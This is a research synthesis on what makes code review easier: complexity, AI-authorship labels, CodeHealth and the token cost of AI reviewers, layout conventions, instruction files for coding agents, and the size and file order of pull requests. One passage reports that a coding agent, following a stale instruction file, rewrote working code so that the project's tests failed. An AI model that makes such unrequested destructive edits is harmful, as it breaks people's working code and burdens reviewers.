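Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, measured reviewers' mistakes directly. They studied code revisions, which are specific edits proposed in response to a reviewer's comment. On GitHub and similar sites, a reviewer can accept such an edit with a single action. Singh and colleagues expected this convenience to be risky when code is complex, because reviewers under a heavier cognitive load might rely on quick judgments and on the suggested edit.

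Each of the 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The code was low or high in complexity, and a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Each participant saw only one combination of complexity and label. The researchers also controlled for whether the revision was correct, so they could tell good decisions from bad ones.

To see how they classified the decisions, suppose a reviewer points out that the refund function refuses customers on day 30. A correct revision changes `< 30` to `<= 30`. An incorrect one changes the `<` in the delivery-date check instead, so the function still refuses customers on day 30 and now also on the day of delivery. Accepting the correct revision or rejecting the incorrect one is appropriate compliance. Accepting the incorrect one is over-compliance, and rejecting the correct one is under-compliance.

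Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was more complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. Singh and colleagues also found no statistical support for the effect of complexity depending on the label, and they treat any differences they saw as preliminary.

This is stronger evidence for simple structure than reading times or ratings, because accepting an incorrect revision lets a fault into the program. It fits the explanation that complex code leads people to rely on the suggestion they are given. But a count of wrong acceptances can't show whether reviewers were less able to recognise a bad revision, or understood it just as well and were more willing to accept it.

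The result supports rewriting code only where the complexity is unnecessary, as in the nested refund function, and not where the refund policy itself has many exceptions. Participants also judged an edit they were given, whereas a reviewer reading a new pull request has to notice the fault before anyone can propose a fix. Complexity might affect noticing a fault more or less strongly than it affects judging an edit.

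### What the AI label changes

Complexity raised the risk, and there was no clear sign that the revision's authorship label mattered. This gives some reason to apply the finding to AI-generated code, although a label changes only what reviewers believe about the code.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Most (64.9%) reported less initial trust in the AI-written ones, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. If they were still uncertain, 19.4% said they would block approval of a human-written pull request, compared with 43.9% for an AI-written one.

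These answers don't necessarily contradict the experiment. The survey asked about whole pull requests, where a reviewer may worry about who will maintain the code or whether the submitter understands it. Singh and colleagues' participants judged a single revision, where those concerns matter less. People may also overestimate how much their caution changes what they do.

Other experiments on labels have had mixed results. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Huang and colleagues in which 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when told that a machine had written them. That study predates today's coding agents and concerned an automated repair tool. In a study of 28 students by Tang and colleagues, participants did more of some kinds of checking and performed better in some respects when told that a language model had written the code.

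A more recent experiment, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), found that an author's apparent seniority biased reviewers but disclosing AI use did not. About 88% of participants reviewed code at least a few times a week. Labelling code as AI-generated is therefore not a reliable way to make experienced reviewers more careful with complex code.

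### CodeHealth and the cost of AI review

CodeHealth, CodeScene's commercial measure, combines several aspects of code structure into a score from 1 to 10 for each file. It is based on code smells, which are patterns that often make code hard to maintain, such as complex methods, deeply nested conditions and duplicated logic. CodeScene calls a file unhealthy if it scores below 4, problematic from 4 up to 9, and healthy at 9 or above.

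*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier evidence from human developers. Across 39 private codebases, files with low CodeHealth scores took considerably longer to develop and contained more defects. Another study found that developers resolved problems more slowly in low-scoring code, especially when they had written little of it themselves, as is often the case for reviewers. But these studies observed existing projects, so the tangled code may not have caused the defects. Parts of a program that solve hard problems may have both.

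Gullstrand Heander and colleagues acknowledge that every study they cite to validate CodeHealth has at least one author affiliated with CodeScene, which provided the scoring tool. The same is true of the experiment by Borg and colleagues in which 75 developers extended other people's code. Markus Borg, who works for CodeScene, also co-authored the new study. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues declare that commercial interests did not compromise the research, and they chose the tool version and score boundaries before running any AI reviewers.

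The new study tested whether CodeHealth also predicts how much it costs to have AI review the code. Four AI agents reviewed 465 pull requests that coding agents had written in 246 popular open-source repositories. They checked each one for security, performance, design and logic, and a fifth agent tried to fix the problems they reported. The researchers ran this process with three language models and counted the tokens used. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and providers charge for them. The researchers preregistered the study after the first reviews had started but before they had looked at the results or run the fixing agent.

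DeepSeek V4 Flash used 6.1% fewer tokens for each additional CodeHealth point, Qwen3.6 used 4.8% fewer and Claude Sonnet 5 used 3.5% fewer, after adjusting for the size of the change, the programming language and the repository. The estimated reduction between a typical unhealthy pull request with a score of 2.8 and a typical healthy one with a score of 9.7 ranged from 22% to 35%. The evidence was weaker for Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.6. The plausible range for Sonnet 5 was 0.1% to 6.8% per point, and the result for Qwen3.6 was no longer clear when the researchers excluded 103 pull requests whose reviews the software had cut short, nearly all because the agent had spiralled.

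The extra work came mainly from reading. Agents reviewing low-scoring code took more turns and retrieved more text, but did not write more comments. They did write more comments on code with more individual smells, 10% to 19% more each time the number of smells doubled. Nobody checked whether the comments were correct, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers found more faults in healthier code.

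File size could account for the whole association. The median file was 2,146 lines long in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy group. The agents could read at most 500 lines at a time, so a long file could require several reads. Once the researchers adjusted for file size, CodeHealth no longer clearly predicted cost for any of the three models.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues interpret file size as part of the harm done by poor structure, because long methods and loosely related code both lengthen files and lower the score. That is plausible, but files can also be long for other reasons, such as automatically generated code or large tables of data, and this sample can't separate these causes. The result gives a team more reason to split up long, disorganised files than to make small edits that only raise the score.

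Among the smells, complex methods and complex conditions correlated modestly with higher costs of fixing code for all three models. Duplicated code did not, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues do not describe the extra tokens an agent uses to reread a long file as cognitive load, although the rereading may resemble a person struggling. Human reviewers build a mental model over time, already know some parts of the program and recognise familiar situations. The researchers could observe only the agents' turns, the text they retrieved and the tokens they produced, not any internal state of understanding.

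Cognitive load also implies that the task strains a limited resource, as complex code strains a person's working memory. A language model's nearest equivalent might be its context limit, the amount of text it can handle at once. Most reviews used only a fraction of that limit, and the data did not show that the agents ran short of any other resource.

The distinction matters when a team chooses what to simplify, because some structures that are difficult for people may add no difficulty for an agent, which can retrieve text again instead of remembering it. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues therefore warn against designing future quality measures to minimise token use, since such measures could stop reflecting what makes code manageable for the people responsible for it.

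## Does a predictable project layout help a reviewer?

Simple structure helps only once the reviewer has opened the right file, and a diff rarely contains everything they need to check. A layout convention is a shared rule about which folder a file belongs in and what to call it. If a file's role follows from its folder and name, a reviewer who knows the rule doesn't have to search for the file or remember where it is.

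The case that a predictable layout helps reviewers rests mostly on inference. Researchers have measured how much time developers spend searching code and how often a search disappoints them, but those studies did not give people the same code change in two different layouts. There is more direct evidence that automatic checks make coding agents follow a project's rules, but it doesn't cover how long people then take to review the code or how many faults they find.

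Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, sets much of a project's layout in advance. Files in `app/controllers/` handle requests from the browser, files in `app/models/` define the data and business rules, and files in `app/views/` produce the pages. A Rails programmer new to a project can guess that `app/models/order.rb` describes an order.

Kelious, Tahri and Bardet (2026), in *CODENS*, relied on this regularity to build a documentation tool. Their scanner used folders to sort the files of a client's Rails application into 17 types, such as controllers, policies and tests, and produced 1,739 entries before a language model analysed any code. An experienced Rails reviewer does much the same when reading a file path. The researchers evaluated the tool's answers to questions, but not how accurately the scanner sorted the files.

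### The refund feature in two layouts

Suppose the shop's Python code follows a Rails-like layout, and a pull request adds `is_refund_due`, with its day-30 fault, in `app/policies/refund_policy.py`. The reviewer wants to know whether `delivery_date` is the day the parcel arrived, which code uses the function's result, and whether the existing refund tests cover day 30. Now suppose a second shop has the same code, but its programmers put files wherever was convenient.

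| What the reviewer needs | Conventional layout | Files opened | Scattered layout | Files opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of `delivery_date` | `app/models/order.py` | 1 | `core/types2.py` | 3 |
| Code that uses the answer | `app/controllers/refunds_controller.py` | 1 | `web/account_pages.py` | 2 |
| Tests | `tests/policies/test_refund_policy.py` | 1 | `checks/october_fixes.py` | 3 |
| Total | | 3 | | 8 |

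In the conventional project, the reviewer can predict all three paths. In the scattered one, the reviewer searches for `delivery_date`, gets a list of files, and opens two wrong ones before finding the definition.

In both projects, the reviewer has to remember three facts about the program: the date refers to arrival, the refunds page acts on the answer, and no test tries day 30. In the conventional project, they also have to remember one rule about where files go, for a total of four things. In the scattered project, they have to remember three separate locations if they want to look at anything again, for a total of six. Someone who has used the convention for years needs hardly any effort to remember the rule.

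These counts are an illustration, and the wrong turns are invented. A developer who had worked on the scattered project for years would know where to look, and an editor that jumps from a name to its definition would save some of the searching. The faulty `<` looks the same in both projects. The conventional layout only gets the reviewer to the tests sooner, where noticing the missing case might prompt them to try day 30.

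### How developers search code

Information foraging theory compares a person looking for information to an animal looking for food. *Information Foraging Theory* (2012) describes information as lying in patches connected by links that take time to follow. In code, a patch might be a file, and a link might be a function call or an entry in a list of files. Cues, such as a file's name, suggest what a link leads to.

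According to Henley, the theory's basic rule is that the best move has the highest ratio of value to cost, *v/c*. Since people rarely know either number in advance, they choose the move with the highest ratio of expected value to expected cost, *E(v)/E(c)*. For example, a reviewer looking for the refund tests might give `test_refund_policy.py` a 90% chance of containing them and expect to spend one minute checking, for a ratio of 0.9. They might give `october_fixes.py` a 10% chance and two minutes, for a ratio of 0.05. They would leave the second file until last, even if it contains the tests.

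Developers often misjudge where to look in code. Piorkowski, Henley and colleagues (2016), in *Foraging and navigations, fundamentally*, found that over half of developers' navigation choices yielded less than they had predicted, and nearly 40% took more effort. In *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information*, developers spent 70 minutes fixing and extending a program they had never seen. They relied on limited and misleading cues to search it, and often failed to find what they were looking for.

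Programmers also spend much of their working day searching. In *The whats and hows of programmers' foraging diets*, Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues (2013) found that nine professionals spent half their time foraging as they debugged code. *Wandercode* (2024) cites another study in which programmers spent 35% of their time on the mechanics of navigation, and evidence that much of this time goes on irrelevant code. According to *Find Unique Usages* (2020), developers often have to find places they have already visited, which is difficult and distracting.

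A path that matches a file's role is an accurate cue, so the theory predicts fewer wrong turns in a conventional layout. But these figures come from people debugging and maintaining code, and reviewers may search less because the diff gives them a starting point. Some foraging is also unavoidable, since a developer has to read code to fix it. A convention that a project follows only most of the time could also mislead a reviewer, as a bad name can. The reviewer could look for refund tests in the expected folder, find none and wrongly conclude that none exist.

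### How often reviewers point to existing code

Reviewers sometimes mention code that the pull request doesn't touch. One reviewer's entire comment on an agent's change was "Use rootedParentOf util function", which referred to a function that already existed elsewhere in the project. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) counted such comments in public GitHub repositories. An automatic tool took the file paths and code names in each comment and looked for them in the version of the project that the contributor had started from. It counted the comment if it found a match outside the files that the pull request changed.

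Of 92,042 comments that people made on agents' pull requests, the tool flagged 6.5% as naming existing code outside the change. When it looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, only 1.1% of comments matched by coincidence. A sample check suggested that about 82% of the tool's flags on agents' pull requests were correct, but that it found only 59% of the real references. Adjusting for both errors gives a share of about 9%, but this estimate is rough because the check found only 21 missed references.

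Even 9% understates how often reviewers look beyond the diff, because it counts only their written comments. A reviewer who opens three existing files and finds no problem may leave no comment.

Such comments were more common in larger repositories, with the odds rising by 35% for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. For instance, if 5% of comments named outside code in a project with 100 code files, about 6.6% would do so in one with 1,000. Most of the rise occurred between repositories with fewer than about 300 code files and those with about 300 to 3,000. Comments on human pull requests showed a similar rise, so the difficulty seems to come with large codebases rather than mainly with agents.

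Farrag suggests that either a larger project has more existing code to mention, or its contributors see a smaller part of the whole and miss things they should have used. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Farrag also didn't measure layout, so a tidy large project might draw just as many of these comments as an untidy one. But if shared functions are kept in a known place, a reviewer can more easily check whether an agent has duplicated one.

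Earlier research that Farrag summarises suggests that reviewers correct this kind of problem when they notice it. In OpenStack, a large open-source project, reviewers pointed out duplicated functionality and other signs of decaying architecture, and authors dealt with most of them. But another study found that developers discussed the architectural effects of only about a third of the changes that significantly altered how a program was divided into modules.

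### Telling coding agents where code goes

Garg (2026), in *Patterns for Reducing Friction in AI-Assisted Development*, describes assistants that put files in `utils/` when the team's convention is `lib/services/`. Garg attributes this to models using patterns common in their training data unless they are given the project's own rules. He proposes giving the model the directory structure and naming conventions before asking for code, but says the benefits have not yet been validated.

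Many teams now write such rules in an instruction file, which a coding agent loads when it starts work. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), the two main files are AGENTS.md, an open format, and CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's agent Claude Code reads. Estimates of their use range from 5% of mature repositories to 21.7% of those that use agents.

Layout is a common subject in these files. *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2025) sorted the section headings of 328 Claude Code files from popular projects. Software architecture was the most common subject, appearing in 72.6% of the files. One file described the project folder by folder, reserving `core/` for interfaces and types that depend on no outside code and `p2p/` for networking.

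*Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2026) analysed rules for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, in 401 repositories. In 59% of the repositories, the rules covered how to create, name or organise files and folders, and in 38% developers asked for new code to follow existing patterns. Layout rules usually made up about 4% of all lines.

### Do agents follow the instructions?

In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether projects followed their own rules. They selected 160 rules that a simple script could verify, many of them about folders and dependencies. They then had a language model judge up to five commits before and after someone added or edited each rule. Average compliance rose from 49% before the update to 72% after.

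Cai and colleagues say this doesn't prove the new wording caused the rise, since developers may have corrected the code by hand at the same time. Most of the projects were also tiny, and about half had a single contributor. On average, more than a quarter of the checks still failed after an update, so a reviewer couldn't assume a new file was in the right place. Eighteen of the 99 developers they surveyed reported that agents ignored rules or that rules had unwanted side effects.

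Instruction files do not seem to help agents find the relevant files in a project. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) measured how many steps agents took to reach a file that the original human fix had changed, and concluded that the instruction files did not give them an effective overview. The agents did follow other advice in the files, such as which tools to use. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable gain in correct solutions from such files in three Python repositories, though it could have missed a gain of up to 10 or 15 percentage points.

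*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) provides the nearest evidence on review. It compared how pull requests fared in 316 repositories, just over half of which had an instruction file in force. Accounting for these files and the repositories' AI policies changed the measured differences between repositories by less than 2.5%. This gives no sign that merely having a file makes agents' changes much easier to merge. However, the comparison did not separate good files from bad ones, and a project may write a file because its agents were already causing problems.

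How to write a better configuration file is also unclear. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that no one had run a controlled test of common advice, such as keeping the file under about 300 lines. Cai and colleagues report that the same researcher varied length, structure and placement and found a negligible effect on compliance. Agents became less likely to comply as they wrote more code in one session.

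An out-of-date instruction file can be worse than none. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two agents in 40 projects where the instructions no longer matched the code. The agents followed the existing code in about 4% of their choices. Adding one sentence to resolve such conflicts raised this to 91%. Without the sentence, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the old instructions in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. A reviewer could therefore face a large diff caused solely by an outdated instruction file.

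Layout rules may go out of date especially quickly. In the projects that Cai and colleagues studied, there were 37 changes for every 100 rules about directory structure, the second-highest rate among 25 categories.

### Rejecting code in the wrong place

A team can also enforce a convention with software. A linter scans code for breaches of fixed rules, such as a file name in the wrong style. An architecture test does the same for the way parts of a program fit together, and fails if one part uses another that it shouldn't. The refund shop could stop its models from depending on the code that handles browser requests with a test like this:

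```python
from pathlib import Path

def test_models_do_not_use_controllers():
    for file in Path("app/models").glob("*.py"):
        assert "app.controllers" not in file.read_text()
```

The test reads every file in the models folder and fails if one mentions the controllers. A comment that mentions them would also make it fail, and it would miss an import written differently. Better tools graph the imports between files and look for any that go in the wrong direction.

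*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turns written instructions into automatic checks of this kind. One example is Microsoft's VS Code editor, whose layers run from basic utilities in `base/` up to the main application in `workbench/`. An agent that needs a function for tidying file paths might put it in `workbench/`, beside the code that calls it, although the convention puts such utilities in `base/`. A check can reject a file created directly under `workbench/` and suggest where to move it while the agent is still working, so the reviewer never sees the mistake.

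Sharma tested the checks on 300 tasks in 12 repositories. Agents with automatic checks complied with 88.3% of the constraints, compared with 67.0% for agents with only the written instructions and 50.3% for agents with a language model's feedback. The code worked as well as before. The figures also cover rules about commands and coding style, so they don't show how much the layout alone improved.

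Automatic checks can replace only the review questions that a program can answer. A check can confirm that `is_refund_due` is in the policies folder, but it can't detect that someone put it in the shipping policy by mistake. Sharma's tool can give only a warning for some of VS Code's rules, such as the one against changing another component's stored settings directly, because identifying a breach requires working out what the code is for. Farrag cites research showing that practitioners often check architecture informally, partly because mapping a system to its intended design takes effort.

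### When a layout gets in the way

A convention saves effort only for people who know it. A Rails programmer reviewing a project organised around business features would have to learn new folders, and code kept in `utils/` at one company might belong elsewhere at another. The framework's usual layout should therefore help newcomers more than a company's own layout. It may also help agents if, as Garg argues, they default to common patterns. But layout may not be the biggest problem for many reviewers, since the reviewers Newman and colleagues surveyed saw no clear change in how often code breaks conventions.

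Conventions can also divide the code too finely. The conventional layout in the refund example spreads one feature over four folders, so the reviewer has to open three files besides the changed one. If the shop had kept everything about refunds in a single short file, the reviewer might have needed only that file and the definition of an order. Each time reviewers open another file, they have to remember what the last one contained.

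Evidence on how these jumps affect review is indirect and mixed. Farrag cites a study in which the share of useful review comments fell as changes touched more files. However, *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) examined more than 37,000 closed pull requests by agents and people, and found no significant link between the number of files or directories changed and whether a pull request was merged. Changes that touch many files often do more work as well, and whether a pull request was merged is a weak measure of how hard it was to review. A team could reduce the jumps by giving each feature its own folder, with the same file names in each. A reviewer could then predict that `refunds/` contains `policy.py` and `tests.py`, and would find them side by side.

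A layout that suits agents may not suit people. Long files seemed to raise the cost of the AI reviews that Gullstrand Heander and colleagues ran, so a team might split its files to save money. Dividing a 2,000-line file of unrelated functions by subject would probably help people too. But if the team split one long calculation across four files, the agent would find each file easy to read, while a human reviewer would have to remember the intermediate results when moving between files.

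## Do smaller, better ordered changes make review easier?

A developer can make a change easier to review without altering the code or moving files, by splitting a large pull request or putting its files in a more sensible reading order. A team can also limit how much anyone reviews in one sitting or give reviewers a checklist.

Reviewers find a larger share of the faults in small changes than in large ones, and they can miss a fault because its file comes last. The evidence for the exact limits that teams often quote is much weaker. Experiments with split changes, better ordering and checklists have mostly not shown that people catch more faults. All of these experiments used human-written code.

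### Where the limits on lines per hour come from

A common rule is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 500 lines an hour. Such limits go back to formal inspections. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, Fagan gave planning rates for operating-system code at IBM, for preparing alone and for the group meeting that followed. He limited sessions to two hours because most teams found errors less efficiently after that. He called his rates conservative, and a team at the insurer Aetna worked about four to six times faster on a business program.

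The 200-to-400-line limit comes from a 2006 study of 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco over ten months. CM Crossroads published a summary of the study by Smart Bear, the company that sold Cisco its review tool.

| Setting | Lines per hour | Longest session | Lines per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, operating-system code | 125 preparing, 150 inspecting | 2 hours | No separate limit |
| Aetna, business program | 709 preparing, 539 inspecting | Not given | Not given |
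| Cisco, conferencing software | Under 300–500 | 60–90 minutes | Under 200–400 |

The IBM and Cisco rows give recommended limits, while the Aetna row gives the speeds the team reached.

Smart Bear judged the Cisco reviews by defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines. Density fell sharply once a review exceeded 200 lines. According to the blog mikeconley.ca, density was also below average in 87% of cases where reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour.

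But defect density can fall even when a reviewer is working just as well. According to mikeconley.ca, the Cisco reviewers found defects at a steady rate, which Smart Bear put at around 15 an hour. Suppose a reviewer finds 15 defects in an hour and then stops. That is 75 defects per thousand lines in a 200-line change, but only about 19 in an 800-line change. The reviewer was equally productive both times but spent too little time on the longer change.

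The Cisco figures are therefore good evidence that reviewers spend too little time on large changes. They provide little evidence that reviewers stop understanding code beyond a particular length. The study also didn't plant known faults in the code, so it couldn't show which ones reviewers missed. Smart Bear arrived at its one-hour limit partly by dividing 400 lines by a rate of 400 lines an hour.

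The rates are still useful for rough planning. The median respondent to Newman and colleagues' survey spent six to ten hours a week on review. That is enough time for 2,400 to 4,000 lines a week at 400 lines an hour, but only about 400 to 700 at Fagan's rates for operating-system code, with preparation time included. Neither source is enough to determine which rate suits generated code.

### Small changes and faults that span two places

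An experiment in which the researchers knew where the faults were provides firmer evidence on size. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked 50 people, 46 of them professional developers, to review three changes to a text editor. Reviewers saw 31 lines with three faults in the smallest change, 233 lines with ten faults in the next, and 490 lines with nine faults in the largest.

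To compare similar faults, the researchers looked at calls that pass two values in the wrong order. In the small change, for example, a function expected a column's old position followed by its new one, but the calling code passed the new one first. Participants found a significantly larger share of faults in the small change. They always reviewed it first, so tiredness may account for some of the difference. But it was also their introduction to an unfamiliar program, which should have made it harder.

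The swapped values are a delocalised fault, meaning one that is impossible or much harder to find without combining information from several parts of the code. Six of the 22 faults were of this kind. Forty-five participants also took a working-memory test, in which they remembered letters while doing arithmetic. Those with higher scores tended to find more delocalised faults, though the association was only moderate, and scores had almost no association with finding other faults. Baum and colleagues concluded that people with average memory can still review code well.

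This result links the working-memory account of review to faults that reviewers missed. If the policy is in another file, the day-30 error in the refund function is a delocalised fault, the sort that a long change could make harder to find.

### Splitting a mixed change in two

Some pull requests are large because they combine unrelated work, such as a new feature and a reorganisation of existing code. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether separating the two helps. The 28 participants, 12 professional developers and 16 students, all reviewed the same changes to a small Java game, about 100 lines across seven files, with three seeded faults. Half received the changes in a single pull request and half received them in two.

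| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14 min 13 s | 13 min 22 s | 0.66 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if splitting had no effect. Only the difference in false alarms is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The two groups understood the purpose of the changes equally well, although participants with two pull requests thought theirs were better organised.

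The result for false alarms is based on seven comments. Di Biase and colleagues chose not to apply the stricter threshold that researchers often use when they test several outcomes at once, and the result would not pass it. But the result has a plausible explanation, because screen recordings showed that people with separate pull requests more often opened related files to see how the code was used. Fewer false alarms would also save the code's authors from having to defend correct code.

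The mixed pull request was already short, so the experiment can't show what happens when an author splits a 2,000-line change. Di Biase and colleagues describe an earlier study by Tao and Kim in which students performed review tasks better when changes were separated, and took about as long. Di Biase and colleagues recommend splitting unrelated changes because it brought some benefits and no measurable drawbacks. This advice is sensible, but it gives a team little reason to expect reviewers to find more faults.

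### The file that comes last

GitHub and Gerrit list the files in a change alphabetically by path. A pull request for the refund feature might therefore appear in this order:

1. `app/controllers/refunds_controller.py`
2. `app/models/order.py`
3. `app/policies/refund_policy.py`
4. `tests/policies/test_refund_policy.py`

The reviewer sees the code that uses the refund decision before the rule that makes it, and reaches the tests at the end.

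In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files shown later received fewer comments, even after adjusting for the number of lines changed and whether the file contained tests. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) puts the drop at around 16% per file. At that rate, the refund tests would receive about 59% as many comments as the first file.

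Comments are only a rough sign of attention, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They gave 106 participants a change with five files of similar length and didn't mention that two of the files contained seeded faults. Some participants saw one faulty file first and the other last, while the rest saw these positions swapped.

One fault was in a function that calculated discounts. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 were due 10% off, but the code checked for levels above 2 and so left out level 2, the same kind of boundary error as in the refund function. The odds of finding the fault were 64% lower when its file came last rather than first. For example, if 60% of participants found it when the file came first, about 35% would find it when the file came last. Participants also kept the last file on screen for less time.

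Position made no difference to the other fault, a missing `break` statement that added an extra shipping charge. Perhaps a missing `break` stands out because the neighbouring cases all have one, while the discount error requires the reader to compare the code with a written rule. The experiment had only one fault of each kind, so it can't confirm this.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for lasting effects of file order in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Developers later changed 56.7% of files in first position as part of a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in 30th position. The difference is small and hard to interpret. Only a pull request with at least 30 files has a 30th file, so the comparison mixes the effect of position with that of size. The measure is also very broad, since more than half of the files in first position counted as buggy.

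In the same study, each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, but this doesn't mean the comments were useless, because reviewers may comment most on code that already has problems.

### Better orders and checklists

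In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers that Rahman, Codabux and Roy summarise, only 10.2% considered alphabetical file order the best, and 63.9% worried that it might make them miss bugs. Many reviewers work around it by starting with the tests, the largest edits or the files mentioned in the description.

Baum and colleagues proposed principles for ordering changes in a review, mainly to keep related parts together and to show information before the reader needs it. If these conflict, keeping related parts together takes priority. The refund change could start with `order.py`, which defines the delivery date, followed by the policy, its tests, and finally the controller that uses the result.

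Baum and colleagues compared some of the best orders under these principles with some of the worst. Reviewers tended to find more faults per hour with the better orders, but the difference could be due to chance, and the experiment had fewer participants than the researchers had calculated they would need.

Any order also leaves some file until last. Fregnan and colleagues suggest putting the most problematic files first, or having authors say in the description where to start. Both direct attention toward the files that seem to need it most and away from the rest.

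A checklist instead tells reviewers what to look for. For the refund function, one item might be "Have I tried the exact value at every limit?" *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explicit guidance helps about 70 participants. The research magazine Horizons reported that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient. In code review research, efficiency usually means faults found per hour, not the share of faults found.

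An older experiment was less encouraging. Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, gave 20 students 156 lines of Java with 18 seeded faults. Half had a checklist. The researchers combined the students' results as if they had worked in teams, and found no significant difference between the checklist and non-checklist teams in faults found, time taken or false alarms.

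In the students' individual results, however, the ten with a checklist found fewer faults between them (60) than the ten without one (82). They also spent less time, averaging 42 minutes instead of 59, so both groups found between eight and nine faults per hour of reading. Perhaps the students with a checklist stopped sooner because they felt they had finished once they reached the end of it. These were beginners reviewing code for the first time, so experienced reviewers might use a checklist differently.

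### Directing attention by risk

Generated changes often cover many files, and a reviewer may not have time to read every file closely. For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked with JetBrains, which makes code editors and a coding agent, and asked practitioners to design a better way to review such changes. Seventeen people who had reviewed generated changes described their difficulties in a workshop, and seven returned to sketch solutions.

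Their design has three levels. The reviewer starts with an overview, such as a diagram of the affected parts of the program or a guided explanation. The reviewer then moves to a risk assessment of each file and line, based partly on how often people have changed them before. Finally, the reviewer reads the change in chunks, each the smallest set of edits that can be applied together without breaking the program or its tests. A chunk can include lines from several files, so a reviewer could see the refund rule alongside the code that depends on it.

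The design treats rarely changed lines as riskier. That may be a reasonable guess for a payment calculation nobody has touched in years, but it doesn't help with a new file like `refund_policy.py`, which has no history. The study did not test whether these ratings lead reviewers to actual faults.

Heander and colleagues argue that reviewers' load comes largely from the author's opacity and less from code that is hard to parse. A coding agent presents simple and doubtful parts of a change with equal confidence, so reviewers can't tell which parts deserve suspicion and feel obliged to check every line. If this is right, clearer names and simpler functions would make each line easier to read, but reviewers still wouldn't know which lines are safe to skim.

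The workshop gives this argument some support. Of the 17 votes participants cast for the problems they considered dangerous, 12 went to the group of problems about trust. But the most common complaints were broken code (13 mentions) and code that didn't match what the person wanted (eight), which the researchers set aside as problems to solve while generating the code. Needless complexity had six mentions, as many as cognitive load. Opacity probably adds work, but a workshop can't measure how much of the load it causes.

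The researchers then showed practitioners an animated demonstration of the design and surveyed them. They discarded 54 of the 97 responses because a language model appeared to have written them. Of the remaining 43 respondents, 63% expected the tool to make review less work than their current tools do, and 52% expected it to take less effort to judge whether code was trustworthy. The survey did not measure actual savings, because respondents had only watched a video of the tool and had not reviewed code with it. About a third had also taken part in the earlier workshops, which may have made them more favourable.

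Respondents rated the chunks highest, at 3.91 out of 5. Several thought that seeing a change in chunks would help them understand it even if the chunks couldn't be merged separately. A review tool could therefore offer some of the benefits of splitting without requiring the author to submit more pull requests.

### Predicting which changes will take the most effort

Teams could give demanding pull requests more time if they could identify them on arrival. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, tried to identify such pull requests from both people and coding agents. Their statistical models used only information available at submission, such as the length of the description, the number of files and lines changed, and the popularity of the project.

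The models explained only 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% in the time to merge. Their predictions of merge time were off by 24 hours on average. Errors were similar for human and agent pull requests. The size of the change predicted effort better than it predicted acceptance.

Part of the difficulty is that merge times include waiting as well as reviewing. The models also didn't analyse what the code does, so they would have treated a long list of routine edits much like an intricate calculation of the same length. A size limit can stop extremely large changes, but it would let through a twelve-line refund function that needs careful checking.

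### What splitting can't do

Splitting a change leaves the total number of lines the same and adds more pull requests to the queue. It can also make a fault harder to find if the author splits closely related code. Suppose a coding agent's first pull request adds this line:

```python
REFUND_LIMIT_DAYS = 30  # last day a customer can ask
```

The next pull request uses it:

```python
    if days_since_delivery < REFUND_LIMIT_DAYS:
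        return True
```

Each pull request looks reasonable by itself. To see the day-30 error, the reviewer has to remember the comment from the first pull request while reading the second, or go back to check. The split has turned a fault that was visible within a few lines into a delocalised one, and finding delocalised faults seems to depend most on working memory. Di Biase and colleagues avoided this problem by separating two changes with different purposes.

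Changes can also be too small to make sense alone. Rahman, Codabux and Roy found that files were least likely to need a later bug fix when they came from pull requests with around ten files, and more likely when the pull request was very small or very large. They suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. But developers may also make many small changes to code that already has problems, so the finding is not a reason to aim for ten files.

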